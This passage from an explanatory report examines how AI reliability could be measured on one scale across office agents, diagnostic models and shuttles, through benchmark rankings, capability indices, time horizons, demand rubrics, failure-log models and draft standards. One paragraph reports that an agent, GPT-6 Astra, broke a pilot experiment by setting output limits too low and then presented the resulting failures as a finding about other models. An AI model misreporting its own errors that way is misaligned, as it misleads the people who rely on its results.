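The real data show the same pattern. On the nine HAL benchmarks, the reliability of rankings was 0.935 to 0.994 for complete systems but 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, it would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

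These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. On Online Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimated the agreement between two scaffolds' rankings at 0.151, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.577.

A buyer choosing between parking agents gets the model and scaffold together, so the result for complete systems should be reassuring. It helps the city less, because the city can't rank its three systems on shared tasks and would have to compare their scores. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark.

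They also estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. This works because an advantage on one benchmark counts for less in a broad average. But every model in such a ranking has to be able to attempt all the benchmarks, and a classifier that reads chest scans can't book a flight. (The next section covers indices that merge benchmarks.)

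### Why shared reliability benchmarks are scarce

A shared reliability benchmark would need tasks from several domains, repeated runs under varied conditions, and graders who know each field. Expert grading is one obstacle. In Bean and colleagues' review, only 1.8% of benchmarks relied entirely on human ratings. The International Network advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgement on a representative sample. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes companies whose staff correct AI systems after release. These corrections amount to new, difficult test cases, but making them takes expert time and slows the service.

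Much of the best data is private. Pan and colleagues say that companies often treat detailed field-test data as proprietary. Even test designers who want to share their questions have reason to withhold them, because models may learn published questions during training or, as happened in HAL, find the answers online.

In some domains, the outcome that matters appears long after the system has answered. A driver who gets the wrong refund may complain within a week, but a hospital may learn of a missed tumour only months later. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that evaluators should check whether people's learning, decisions and collaboration improve over time, and that they rarely validate benchmarks against such outcomes. This supports the claim that evidence linking benchmark results to these outcomes is missing, but it doesn't show that delay is the main cause.

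Repeated runs multiply the cost. HAL's runs cost about $40,000 in total, or about $1.84 each on average. Running everything five times, as Rabanser and colleagues recommend, would have cost about $200,000. Adding five runs for each of their three kinds of disturbance would have brought the total to about $800,000. The HAL team had already skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it estimated that this would cost about $20,000.

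Developers have stronger reasons to spend money on capability scores. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) describes leaderboards as publicity tools that influence investors and buyers. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that a review under the European Commission's Joint Research Centre listed misaligned incentives among nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking. Both papers support the argument about incentives, but neither measures how much a developer gains from a high score. The life cycle that Vendrow and colleagues describe has a similar effect, since a developer gets little credit for raising a score from 95% to 99.9% on a benchmark that others have abandoned.

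Evidence on how often developers report reliability is mostly indirect. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark, and for 98.2% of them only one party had reported a result. In the 180 pairings where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, the outsiders' entries gave an average of 16.6% of the basic details needed to reproduce the test, and the developers' entries gave 0.0%. Some details may have been lost when the project gathered results from leaderboards and other databases. These figures concern reproducibility rather than consistency or calibration scores, but a buyer who can't repeat a test also can't check a developer's claim about consistency.

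### Do better laboratory metrics mean better results in use?

Suppose someone paid for a shared set of reliability metrics. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that improving such metrics might still leave performance in use unchanged. It funded a Stanford team that evaluated more than 500 image models on recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images and identifying land use from satellites. The team used five metrics:

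- accuracy on data like the training data
- accuracy on slightly different data
- detection of data unlike anything in training
- calibration
- resistance to deliberately altered images

Almost every change to training improved only one metric. For example, adding edited copies of the training images improved performance on slightly different data but did not clearly improve calibration. CSET infers that metrics nobody has measured, including performance in the real world, may not improve either. It therefore advises regulators against using a single specification or test for reliability.

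The inference is reasonable but indirect, because the study has no data from deployed systems. Models first trained on a broad, loosely related task are an important exception, since they improved on several metrics at once and beat models trained from scratch by more than 10% on a combined score. Today's language models all start with broad training of this kind, so the finding about narrow fixes may apply less to them. However, the results for 15 agents in an earlier section are closer to CSET's view, since their accuracy was only weakly related to their robustness.

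Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to US guidance on benchmark testing, partly addresses the gap that worries CSET. It recommends that evaluators adopt the repeated runs, disturbances and confidence ratings from Princeton's study of agents. Each added condition narrows that gap by letting evaluators measure something they previously did not. If the parking agent has to cope with timeouts in the test, a good score is at least some evidence that it can cope with them in the office.

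The reply works only for conditions that somebody thought to include. Princeton University describes its findings as "directionally consistent" with field reports of a gap between benchmarks and deployment, which is much weaker than showing that agents with higher reliability scores later failed less often. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company could require minimum scores for consistency and predictability before a customer-service agent leaves a pilot. They also warn that organisations could use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early, and want human oversight and incident monitoring to continue alongside the tests.

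### How well benchmarks predict later results

Patel and colleagues propose judging a benchmark by its *predictive validity*, meaning how well its rankings match rankings on new tasks. They report on a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. On the planning track, the rank correlation between the public leaderboard and a hidden test was 0.69 across 20 teams, and average scores fell 11.3 points. On the execution track, the correlation was −0.13 across 13 teams, with a 95% interval from about −0.64 to 0.45. The planning rankings were fairly similar on the hidden test, but the execution result is too uncertain to support any conclusion.

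Correlations varied more across different benchmarks. Patel and colleagues cite an analysis of six agent benchmarks in which rank correlations between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. All these figures compare one test with another, so they don't directly measure performance in deployment.

Rankings seem to change less than scores do when the test changes. Paul reports in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* that models kept nearly the same order across 264,761 paraphrased questions. The order also stayed the same between SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, and its successor, SWE-bench Pro, while the score fell from 93.9% to 77.8%. The newer test may just be harder. A stable order helps someone choosing a coding agent, but the city has no such order to rely on because its three systems don't share a benchmark.

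Few studies compare benchmark scores with real-world outcomes. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) asked models to predict which new ventures would raise the most money, and later compared their predictions with the funds raised. Of three benchmarks, only Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, had a statistically significant link with how strongly a model's predictions correlated with the funds raised. Models that scored one standard deviation higher on it had correlations about 0.15 higher. So a benchmark score can carry over to a quite different task, but a buyer wouldn't have known beforehand which of the three benchmarks to trust.

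*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) describes a case in which models' performance dropped to 34% and 44% on two measures when real people used them in conversation. The benchmark had assumed that patients give all the relevant information in one clear message and then follow the model's advice perfectly. A developer could test these assumptions by recruiting patients to use the model, but this would make the benchmark slower and more expensive to run.

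## Putting different tasks on one scale

Researchers have tried four ways of putting different tasks on one scale, mostly with language models. They have averaged several scores for each system, inferred ability and difficulty from a large table of results, measured each task by how long a person takes to do it, and rated what each task demands.

### Averaging the properties of one system

Rabanser and colleagues calculate their overall reliability score as

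R = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3.

Consistency is the average of outcome, trajectory and resource consistency. Predictability is 1 minus the Brier score, and robustness is the average of the accuracy ratios for faults, format changes and paraphrases. The overall average does not include safety.

The overall score gives equal weight to its three parts, not to each metric, so the Brier score counts for a third of the total and outcome consistency for only a ninth. The steady and erratic agents from earlier sections have outcome consistencies of 1 and 0.04, yet this difference changes the overall score by only 0.11. A buyer who thinks of reliability mainly as getting the same result every time would probably want outcome consistency to count for more. Princeton University also calculates how stable an agent's stated confidence is across runs, but leaves this out of the average.

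Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. The table uses the GAIA scores of two agents in the Princeton study.

| Score on GAIA | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Predictability | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Average with 60% on consistency, 20% on each other part | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Average with 60% on predictability, 20% on each other part | 0.79 | 0.75 |

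An office that must treat identical claims identically might give consistency 60% of the weight, while one whose clerks take over doubtful cases might give 60% to predictability. Both choices are sensible, but they favour different agents. If the other two parts share the remaining weight equally, the agents' ranking changes once consistency's weight exceeds about 37%, close to the default of a third. Rabanser and colleagues advise users to look at the individual metrics as well.

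### Do the properties move together?

If all the parts of a score rose and fell together, almost any weights would give the same ranking. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, 2023) describes an early test of this, the CSET-funded study of more than 500 image models. The Stanford team combined five properties into a weighted average, the "holistic reliability score", and calculated the correlation between each pair. The team found very little, so a model's accuracy on familiar images was a poor guide to its calibration or its resistance to altered images.

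An average of unrelated properties hides most of the differences between systems. If five properties have equal variance and are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with their average, so the average accounts for only a fifth of the variation in any one of them.

However, the team adjusted its correlations for the training techniques. Broad pre-training and combining several different models each raised all five properties at once, so the properties may be more strongly correlated across models with very different training. Results for newer agents are also mixed. In the Princeton study, accuracy was closely related to predictability but only weakly to robustness.

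The Stanford score applied one formula to three different fields. But it can't show whether a cancer model is more reliable than a wildlife model, because their datasets differ in difficulty.

### Ranking systems across many tasks

Averaging over tasks raises the same weighting problem. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares a benchmark to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. *Cardinal* benchmarks average the models' scores. *Ordinal* benchmarks use only each task's ranking of the models, usually by counting how often each model beats the others.

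Ordinal benchmarks avoid adding up points that are easy to gain on one task and hard to gain on another. But they are subject to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. In Zhang and Hardt's version, no method of combining rankings can meet all four of these conditions:

- The method works for any set of rankings that the tasks might produce.
- A model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
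- No single task dictates the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two, not on which other models took part.

Common ordinal benchmarks fail the last condition. In an example adapted from Zhang and Hardt, a city compares parking agents A, B and C on nine kinds of request. From best to worst, the order is A, B, C on four kinds, B, C, A on three and C, A, B on two. Comparing each agent with the other two on all nine kinds gives 18 comparisons per agent. A and B win 10 each and C wins 7, so A and B tie.

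Agent D then enters and ranks immediately below B on every kind of request. The order of A, B and C stays the same on each kind, but A beats D on only six kinds, while B beats D on all nine, so A now has 16 wins and B has 19. (The paper gives A one win too many, which does not affect the order.) A vendor could therefore push its agent to the top by also entering a slightly worse version of it.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes getting around the theorem by dropping the first condition and assuming that only certain patterns of rankings occur. In the example, A ranks above B on a majority of the nine kinds of task, B above C on a majority, and C above A on a majority, so majority voting produces a cycle. If the two kinds that produce the order C, A, B are removed, A ranks above both B and C on a majority of the remaining seven, and B ranks above C on all seven. Adding D would not change that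 order. The assumption is plausible when the tasks are similar, but much less so for a mixture of driving, medicine and office work.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to cardinal benchmarks, so Zhang and Hardt measured how easily the rankings from these benchmarks change. They replaced some of each task's correct labels with random ones. This narrows the gaps between models on that task without changing their expected order. When scores are averaged across tasks, it has the same effect as giving that task less weight. They then used an algorithm to search for the amount of noise in each task that would change the overall ranking most.

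Across seven cardinal benchmarks, the overall ranking was easier to disturb when the order of the models varied more from task to task, with a correlation of 0.96. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has very varied tasks, the search reversed the order of 54% of model pairs and moved one model about 85 places out of 100. On GLUE, a set of fairly similar language tasks, it reversed 11%. The correlation was weaker, at 0.61, across eleven ordinal benchmarks, whose rankings were disturbed by adding models.

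These are worst cases. The search could randomise 99% of a task's labels, which almost removes the task, and few people would choose the weights that distort the ranking most. When the search had to keep at least half of the labels, it still reversed 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and moved one model about 45 places. Some of the ordinal results are smaller than they sound. Seven of the ordinal benchmarks rank image generators and cover only 26 models, and the test looked at the top fifth, so moving half the length of the ranking means moving about two places.

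The trade-off is still a serious problem for a ranking across domains, because a benchmark covering driving, medicine and office work would be extremely diverse. Its ranking would probably depend heavily on the weight given to each domain, even if the same systems could attempt all the tasks.

### Inferring ability and difficulty from many results

An average treats a point on an easy test like a point on a hard one. *Item response theory*, which test designers developed to compare pupils who sat different exams, estimates the difficulty of each test along with the ability of each test-taker. NIST's mixed model, described earlier, does something similar for the questions within a benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the idea to whole benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the research group that publishes it, the formula is

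expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 extra points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

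Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale, using models tested on several benchmarks to link them. If the same models score 80% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second must be harder, and Epoch AI adjusts for this when rating a model tested only on the second. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two.

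*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the approach to forecast capabilities and look for sudden accelerations in progress. A good measure of average performance is enough for both uses. The index doesn't measure how results vary between runs, so it couldn't distinguish the steady agent from the erratic one.

The formula suggests how hard it is to reach very low failure rates. Raising a score from 90% to 99% takes about 11 points of capability on ARC-AGI and 30 on WeirdML, and going from 99% to 99.9% takes nearly as many again. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are only 20 points apart. The index can't test this prediction above 99.9%, because Epoch AI counts any higher score as 99.9%, so one failure in a million is scored the same as one in 1,000.

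A larger problem for the city is that the index needs systems to take the same tests. Suppose Epoch AI added ten driving benchmarks, and ten driving systems that had taken no other tests. Adding 100 points to the capability of every driving system and the difficulty of every driving benchmark would leave each difference C − D unchanged, and so every expected score. The results would fit equally well whether the driving systems were far above GPT-5 or far below it. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own domain.

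Rankings change with the domain even among language models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On a version limited to software engineering, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164.

### Equal on the index, unequal at work

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie at the top of the general index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, which was 17 points below Fable 5.2. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

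According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each percentage is the share of items met on the checklist for human work, and only a score of 100% would justify handing over the task. The percentages are therefore not success rates. If a task had ten items and an agent met each one independently 82% of the time, it would meet all ten 14% of the time. At 65%, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. Real items are not independent, but a modest difference between two agents' scores can still mean a large difference in how often they complete the task, or no difference if both always miss at least one item.

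Hong and colleagues also describe a failure that a benchmark average would hide. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about the models.

Which of two models ranks higher can depend on the tasks chosen. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 domains, including law, finance and chip design, although they consider it poor at software engineering. They chose domains where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable and deliberately left out government, so the ranking is of little use for government work such as a parking office's.

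### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more intuitive scale, the time a human expert needs to complete a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Contractors with relevant experience attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. An agent attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human time, and the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80% are the agent's 50% and 80% *time horizons*. They measure the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

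GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (95% interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours), and METR estimates about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) described its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated in a February progress report. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The scale therefore has no dependable values for the strongest current models.

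Metavert notes that the 80% horizon is always much shorter than the 50% horizon. The size of the gap shows how well task length predicts failure. If the two horizons were close together, the success rate would drop sharply at a certain length, and a manager could avoid most failures by giving the agent shorter tasks. A wide gap means that the agent also fails a fair number of short tasks, for reasons that have little to do with length.

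Even an 80% success rate is far too low for work that nobody checks. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### Is the failure rate constant?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that the horizons may reflect a constant failure rate. On this reading, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human-equivalent work, so its success rate on a task of length t is

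P(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. This is the engineering formula for failure-free operation with a constant failure rate, which for GPT-5 would be about 0.3 failures per hour of human work.

If the reading is right, the 50% figure is enough to calculate the horizon at any level of reliability. The table compares the horizons calculated this way for GPT-5 with those from two hypothetical curves that are logistic in the logarithm of task length, the general shape that METR fits.

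| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve, 80% horizon a quarter of the 50% horizon | Logistic curve, 80% horizon a seventh of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 34 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 83 seconds | 13 seconds |

All three curves have the same 50% horizon, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of nine. A buyer who needs 99% reliability therefore can't safely extrapolate from the 50% horizon.

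The argument for a constant failure rate is that a long task consists of many steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If the rate were constant, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon for every model, so both would grow at the same pace. METR finds very similar trends for the two, but this is weak support because any curve that kept its shape from model to model would produce the same pattern, and METR calculates both of a model's horizons from the same fitted curve.

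METR's results for individual tasks are strong evidence against the simplest version. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it failed at a constant rate, with a half-life of 137 minutes, all six runs would have the same result on at most about 7% of these tasks, not two-thirds. GPT-5 is therefore much more like the steady agent than the erratic one.

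The rate might still be constant within each task but differ between tasks. That mix of high and low rates would lower success on short tasks compared with a single rate that has the same half-life, so the constant-rate column in the table would be too optimistic at 80% and 99%. Agents can also notice and repair mistakes, especially when debugging a complex system, which is METR's typical long task, so a mistake doesn't always lead to failure. The half-life is probably best used as a rough summary of an average, not as a law about how agents fail.

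Horizons also depend on the domain. METR found that horizons in other fields grew similarly but differed in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Its main tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result. When METR (2026) revised the task suite in January, it stressed the importance of defining which tasks a horizon covers.

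Neither the shuttle nor the diagnostic model fits the scale well. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because people could easily divide the work. By the same rule, reading 1,000 scans is a task of a few minutes done 1,000 times, and a day on a shuttle route is a series of short trips. A better diagnostic model could not show a week-long horizon, because no scan takes a week to read.

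The city could instead use failures per hour of human work as the unit. Suppose a radiologist needs 5 minutes per scan, a clerk needs 10 minutes per conversation, and the shuttle averages 20 mph. The vendors' figures would then convert to 0.72 wrong readings, 0.9 uncompleted conversations and 0.002 takeovers per hour. The shuttle seems hundreds of times more reliable than the other two only because the city is still counting three different kinds of event.

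### Rating what each task demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, define difficulty without using any AI system's results. They wrote 18 rubrics, each running from 0 to 5 or more, for demands such as logical reasoning, attention, knowledge of the natural sciences, and understanding other people's minds. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The questions covered 63 tasks and included medical calculations, law school admission tests and civil service exams.

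Five people also rated a sample. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86.

The team then ran 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on every scale. For each level of a demand, it used only questions whose other demands were no higher, so that those demands were less likely to cause a failure. An ability of 4 means the model solves about half of the questions at exactly level 4.

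One of the 15 models, a small 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, has ability levels of 4.2 to 4.5 on three kinds of reasoning. A typical school mathematics problem from GSM8K requires levels of only 0 to 2 on those scales, and the model scored 90.5% on that benchmark. The olympiad problems in the harder half of OlymMATH require levels of around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model scored 13.3% on them. These ratings explain why its scores differ so much on two benchmarks that are both meant to test mathematical reasoning.

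The ratings can also show what a benchmark really tests. Zhou and colleagues found that MedCalcBench, which is meant to test medical calculation, mainly tests whether a model can scan a text attentively and find the right information. A hospital that chose a model by its score on this benchmark might learn little about the model's medical knowledge.

To test the scales, the team trained a predictor for each model to estimate its chance of success on each question from the demand ratings alone. The team then tried the predictors on questions like those used in training, on tasks left out of training, and on entire benchmarks left out of training.

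| Questions | Discrimination (AUROC) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training questions | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

Average accuracy has an AUROC of 0.5 for this purpose, because it gives every question the same chance of success. The team also trained a language model to predict success directly from the text of the question, which is a harder baseline to beat. That model did about as well as the ratings on familiar questions and nearly as well on new tasks (0.79), but its performance dropped much more on new benchmarks. The main benefit of the ratings therefore seems to be that they carry over better to unfamiliar material, which a comparison across domains needs.

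However, an AUROC of 0.75 may not hold for a particular office. Mixing easy and hard tasks raises the AUROC, as the section on confidence explained, and these benchmarks range from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. If nearly all of a parking office's requests have similar demands, the predictor would have little basis for distinguishing them. An average calibration error of four percentage points is tolerable for choosing between models, but far too large to show that a system fails less than 1% of the time.

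Zhou and colleagues argue that the abilities they measure stay meaningful as models change, because one model's profile doesn't depend on which other models the tester includes. In item response theory, by contrast, the estimates depend heavily on the population of models and tests. The rated scales may still need extending, because the set has very few questions at the top level and the most accurate of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1, is now old.

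### Which scale could cover the city's three systems?

The table shows what each approach would need from the city's systems.

| Approach | What it needs | Parking agent | Diagnostic model | Shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged reliability score | Repeated runs, disturbances and stated confidence | Available | Mostly available | Mainly in simulation |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Tests that other systems have also taken | Available for the underlying model | Missing | Missing |
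| Time horizon | Separate tasks that take people different lengths of time | Only for longer cases | Missing | Missing |
| Rated demands | Rubrics for the skills involved | Available for text | No rubrics for images | No rubrics for driving |

Only the averaged score could now cover driving, medicine and office work. Someone would still have to decide what counts as confidence for a shuttle, and the results would depend on the weights and on how hard each system's test was. The Epoch index and the demand scales currently cover only language models. METR's horizon could cover other agents that do office work, but it is a poor fit for work made up of many short, similar tasks.

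Rating the demands of each task seems the most promising basis for a wider scale, because experts can do this even if no system has attempted tasks from both domains. Zhou and colleagues say others could extend the method to robotics and to systems that handle images, but their rubrics exclude both and do not fully cover navigation. Someone would have to write rubrics for seeing, steering and reacting in time, and then check that they predict failures on roads and in hospitals. The city would also get a profile of each system's abilities rather than a single ranking, because level 4 in navigation and level 4 in medical knowledge are on different scales.

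## Standards and shared testing programmes

Standards bodies, government institutes and industry groups are trying to agree on common ways to test AI systems and report the results. Most of their efforts would standardise only one part of a comparison. The table shows what each part could involve for parking offices in several cities that wanted to compare their agents.

| What becomes common | What the offices might agree on | What could still differ |
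|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | A wrong refund is a failure | How hard each office looks for wrong refunds |
| Procedure | Testers run each task five times and publish their settings | The tasks and the formula for the score |
| Metric | The share of tasks that succeed on all five runs | The tasks |
| Test | The same 300 requests and the same answer key | The score that each office considers good enough |
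| Threshold | At least 95% of tasks | How closely the test resembles each office's work |

The meaning of a threshold depends on how the test is defined. A 95% pass mark would mean little if one office tested its agent on address changes and another on disputed fines.

### Vocabulary

AI researchers use "benchmark" to mean a set of tasks, but *Overview of differentiated benchmarking of AI system quality characteristics*, the draft of ISO/IEC technical report TR 42106, defines it as a "reference point against which comparisons can be made", such as a target value. The drafters searched the terminology databases of three standards organisations for "benchmarking" and reduced the 76 results, all from ISO, to 14 definitions. A vendor that says its agent "meets the benchmark" may therefore mean that the agent did well on a known test or that it reached a target the vendor chose.

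ISO/IEC's planned specification on reliability, TS 25570, would add to the conflicting definitions described in the first section. Its outline, *Outline for Form 4*, uses the engineering definition for a "reliability level". It defines the reliability of the whole system as a "collective measure" of the levels in the system's modes of operation, but gives no formula for combining them. Suppose the parking agent has a 98% chance of a day without a failure when a clerk reviews its refunds, and an 80% chance when nobody does. If the clerk works nine days in ten, an assessor who averages across days would report about 96%, while one who uses the weakest mode would report 80%.

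### Estimating reliability from failure logs

ISO/IEC still listed TS 25570 as a working draft in May 2026. Under the approach in the outline, an assessor fits a statistical model to the failure log and uses it to predict future failures. If M(t) is the expected number of failures up to time t, a nonhomogeneous Poisson process gives the chance of no failure in the next x hours as

e^(−(M(t + x) − M(t))).

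"Nonhomogeneous" means that the failure rate can change over time, as in the earlier model of California disengagements. The outline also lists spline models, which join smooth pieces of curve without assuming one overall formula, and four named models that give M(t) a particular shape. The Gompertz and Weibull curves can rise slowly, speed up and then level off. The other two come from software engineering:

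- Musa's basic model: M(t) = N(1 − e^(−rt/N))
- The Musa–Okumoto model: M(t) = ln(1 + rθt)/θ

Here r is the initial failure rate. The basic model assumes that the system will produce a limited number of failures, N, before engineers remove every fault. In the Musa–Okumoto model, the number of failures has no limit, and θ sets how quickly they become rarer.

The choice between these models can matter a lot. Suppose the parking agent starts out failing 10 times per 1,000 conversations and has logged 63 failures after 10,000 conversations. Both models can match these figures, the first with N = 100 and the second with θ = 0.01355 (t is in thousands of conversations).

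| Model | Failures per 1,000 after 10,000 conversations | Failures per 1,000 after 40,000 | Chance of no failure in the 1,000 after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musa's basic model | 3.7 | 0.18 | 84% |
| Musa–Okumoto | 4.2 | 1.6 | 21% |

The exact timing of the failures would help an assessor choose a model, but several models often fit a short log about equally well. The best model differs by company even among self-driving cars. According to the outline, the Gompertz model fitted the records of Waymo and Cruise well, the Weibull model those of Pony AI, and the Musa–Okumoto model those of Zoox. If a standard lists the models without a rule for choosing among them, assessors could follow it and still get different results.

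The bank example in the outline also shows why the final text will need careful units. The example gives the rule engine a 10⁻⁸ chance of running for one hour without a failure. At a constant rate, that would mean about 18 failures an hour, which is odd for software that had passed extensive testing. If the drafters meant the chance of a failure, the engine was already far better than the bank's goal, and nobody needed to look for more faults.

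Failure logs should work fairly well for a chatbot's outages and malformed replies, because software can record these automatically. But a wrong answer enters the log only if somebody notices it. If staff catch 40% of wrong refunds in January and 20% in June, the logged rate of wrong refunds halves even if the true rate stays the same.

The software models also assume that engineers remove faults gradually. But a new instruction or model can change a chatbot's answers everywhere at once, so the failure rate may jump instead of following a smooth curve. The outline does suggest counting supplier updates that break a product. If four updates broke it in two years, a constant-rate model gives a 37% chance that none will in the next six months. Four events are very few, but a failure log can at least provide the data for this estimate.

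### Procedures for running tests

NIST has drafted a guide to benchmark testing of language models and agents, called AI 800-2. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the announcement of January 2026, the practices fall into three groups: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guide is voluntary, and evaluators choose their own benchmarks. (Its companion AI 800-3 covers the statistics described earlier.)

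Princeton University asked NIST to give reliability much more weight in its draft. Princeton's comment notes that NIST's own risk framework treats "valid and reliable" as the basis of trustworthiness, while the draft concentrates on capability. For instance, the draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to add reliability to its principles for designing a test, alongside comparability, realism and cost control.

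They also want reports to include:

- separate scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety
- the variation between runs on each task
- the worst outcomes and the spread of severity, as well as the average
- whether the system will work alone or under human review

They strongly support publishing full records of agents' runs, because accuracy scores alone would not have revealed the wrong charges and refunds in their study.

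These changes would make reliability results much easier to check. They wouldn't make a parking agent's score comparable with a diagnostic model's, because evaluators would still choose the tasks and the strength of the disturbances. The Princeton researchers argue that the four properties must be fundamental because aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control all arrived at them independently. That is a good reason to report on all four in any domain. But each industry has its own standards, so they agree on which properties to assess but not on the numbers.

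NIST took comments on AI 800-2 until March 31, 2026, and other bodies were still citing the initial draft in July. Its AI centre has a new name and now lists national security first among its duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says its evaluations of risky capabilities will focus on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre's latest draft guidance, which NIST says is open for comment until February 2027, concerns how much AI adds to what people can do. An agreement to support AI evaluation in federal procurement is closer to what the city needs.

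#### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its guidance on automated testing in July 2026. Members had reached a preliminary consensus at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, as NIST (2026) reports. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls the guidance the Network's first best-practice document.

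The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, mostly tests of capability. It covers choosing a test, designing and running the evaluation, and finding bugs in it. Under one rule, which is useful for any comparison, evaluators should always score outputs in the same way but may give each model different prompts to measure its best performance. Suppose agent A scores 80% and agent B 70% with identical instructions, but A scores 82% and B 88% with instructions written for each. Both comparisons are fair, but the city should use whichever matches how it will set up the agent.

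The Network does not cover how to build tests or interpret results. It also excludes tests of agents, adversarial testing, expert assessment, studies of how much a model helps its users, and tests of a model's behavioural tendencies. Deciding whether 94% on one test is better than 85% on another is a matter of interpretation, so the main difficulty in comparing domains is outside the Network's scope.

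The International Network refers readers to other works on the reliability of agents, including NIST's AI 800-2 and the study by Rabanser and colleagues. The Princeton researchers had found so little about reliability in AI 800-2 that they asked NIST to add it. An evaluator who follows these references will therefore get most of the practical help from a single academic study, the one by Rabanser and colleagues.

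#### A method for building tailored tests

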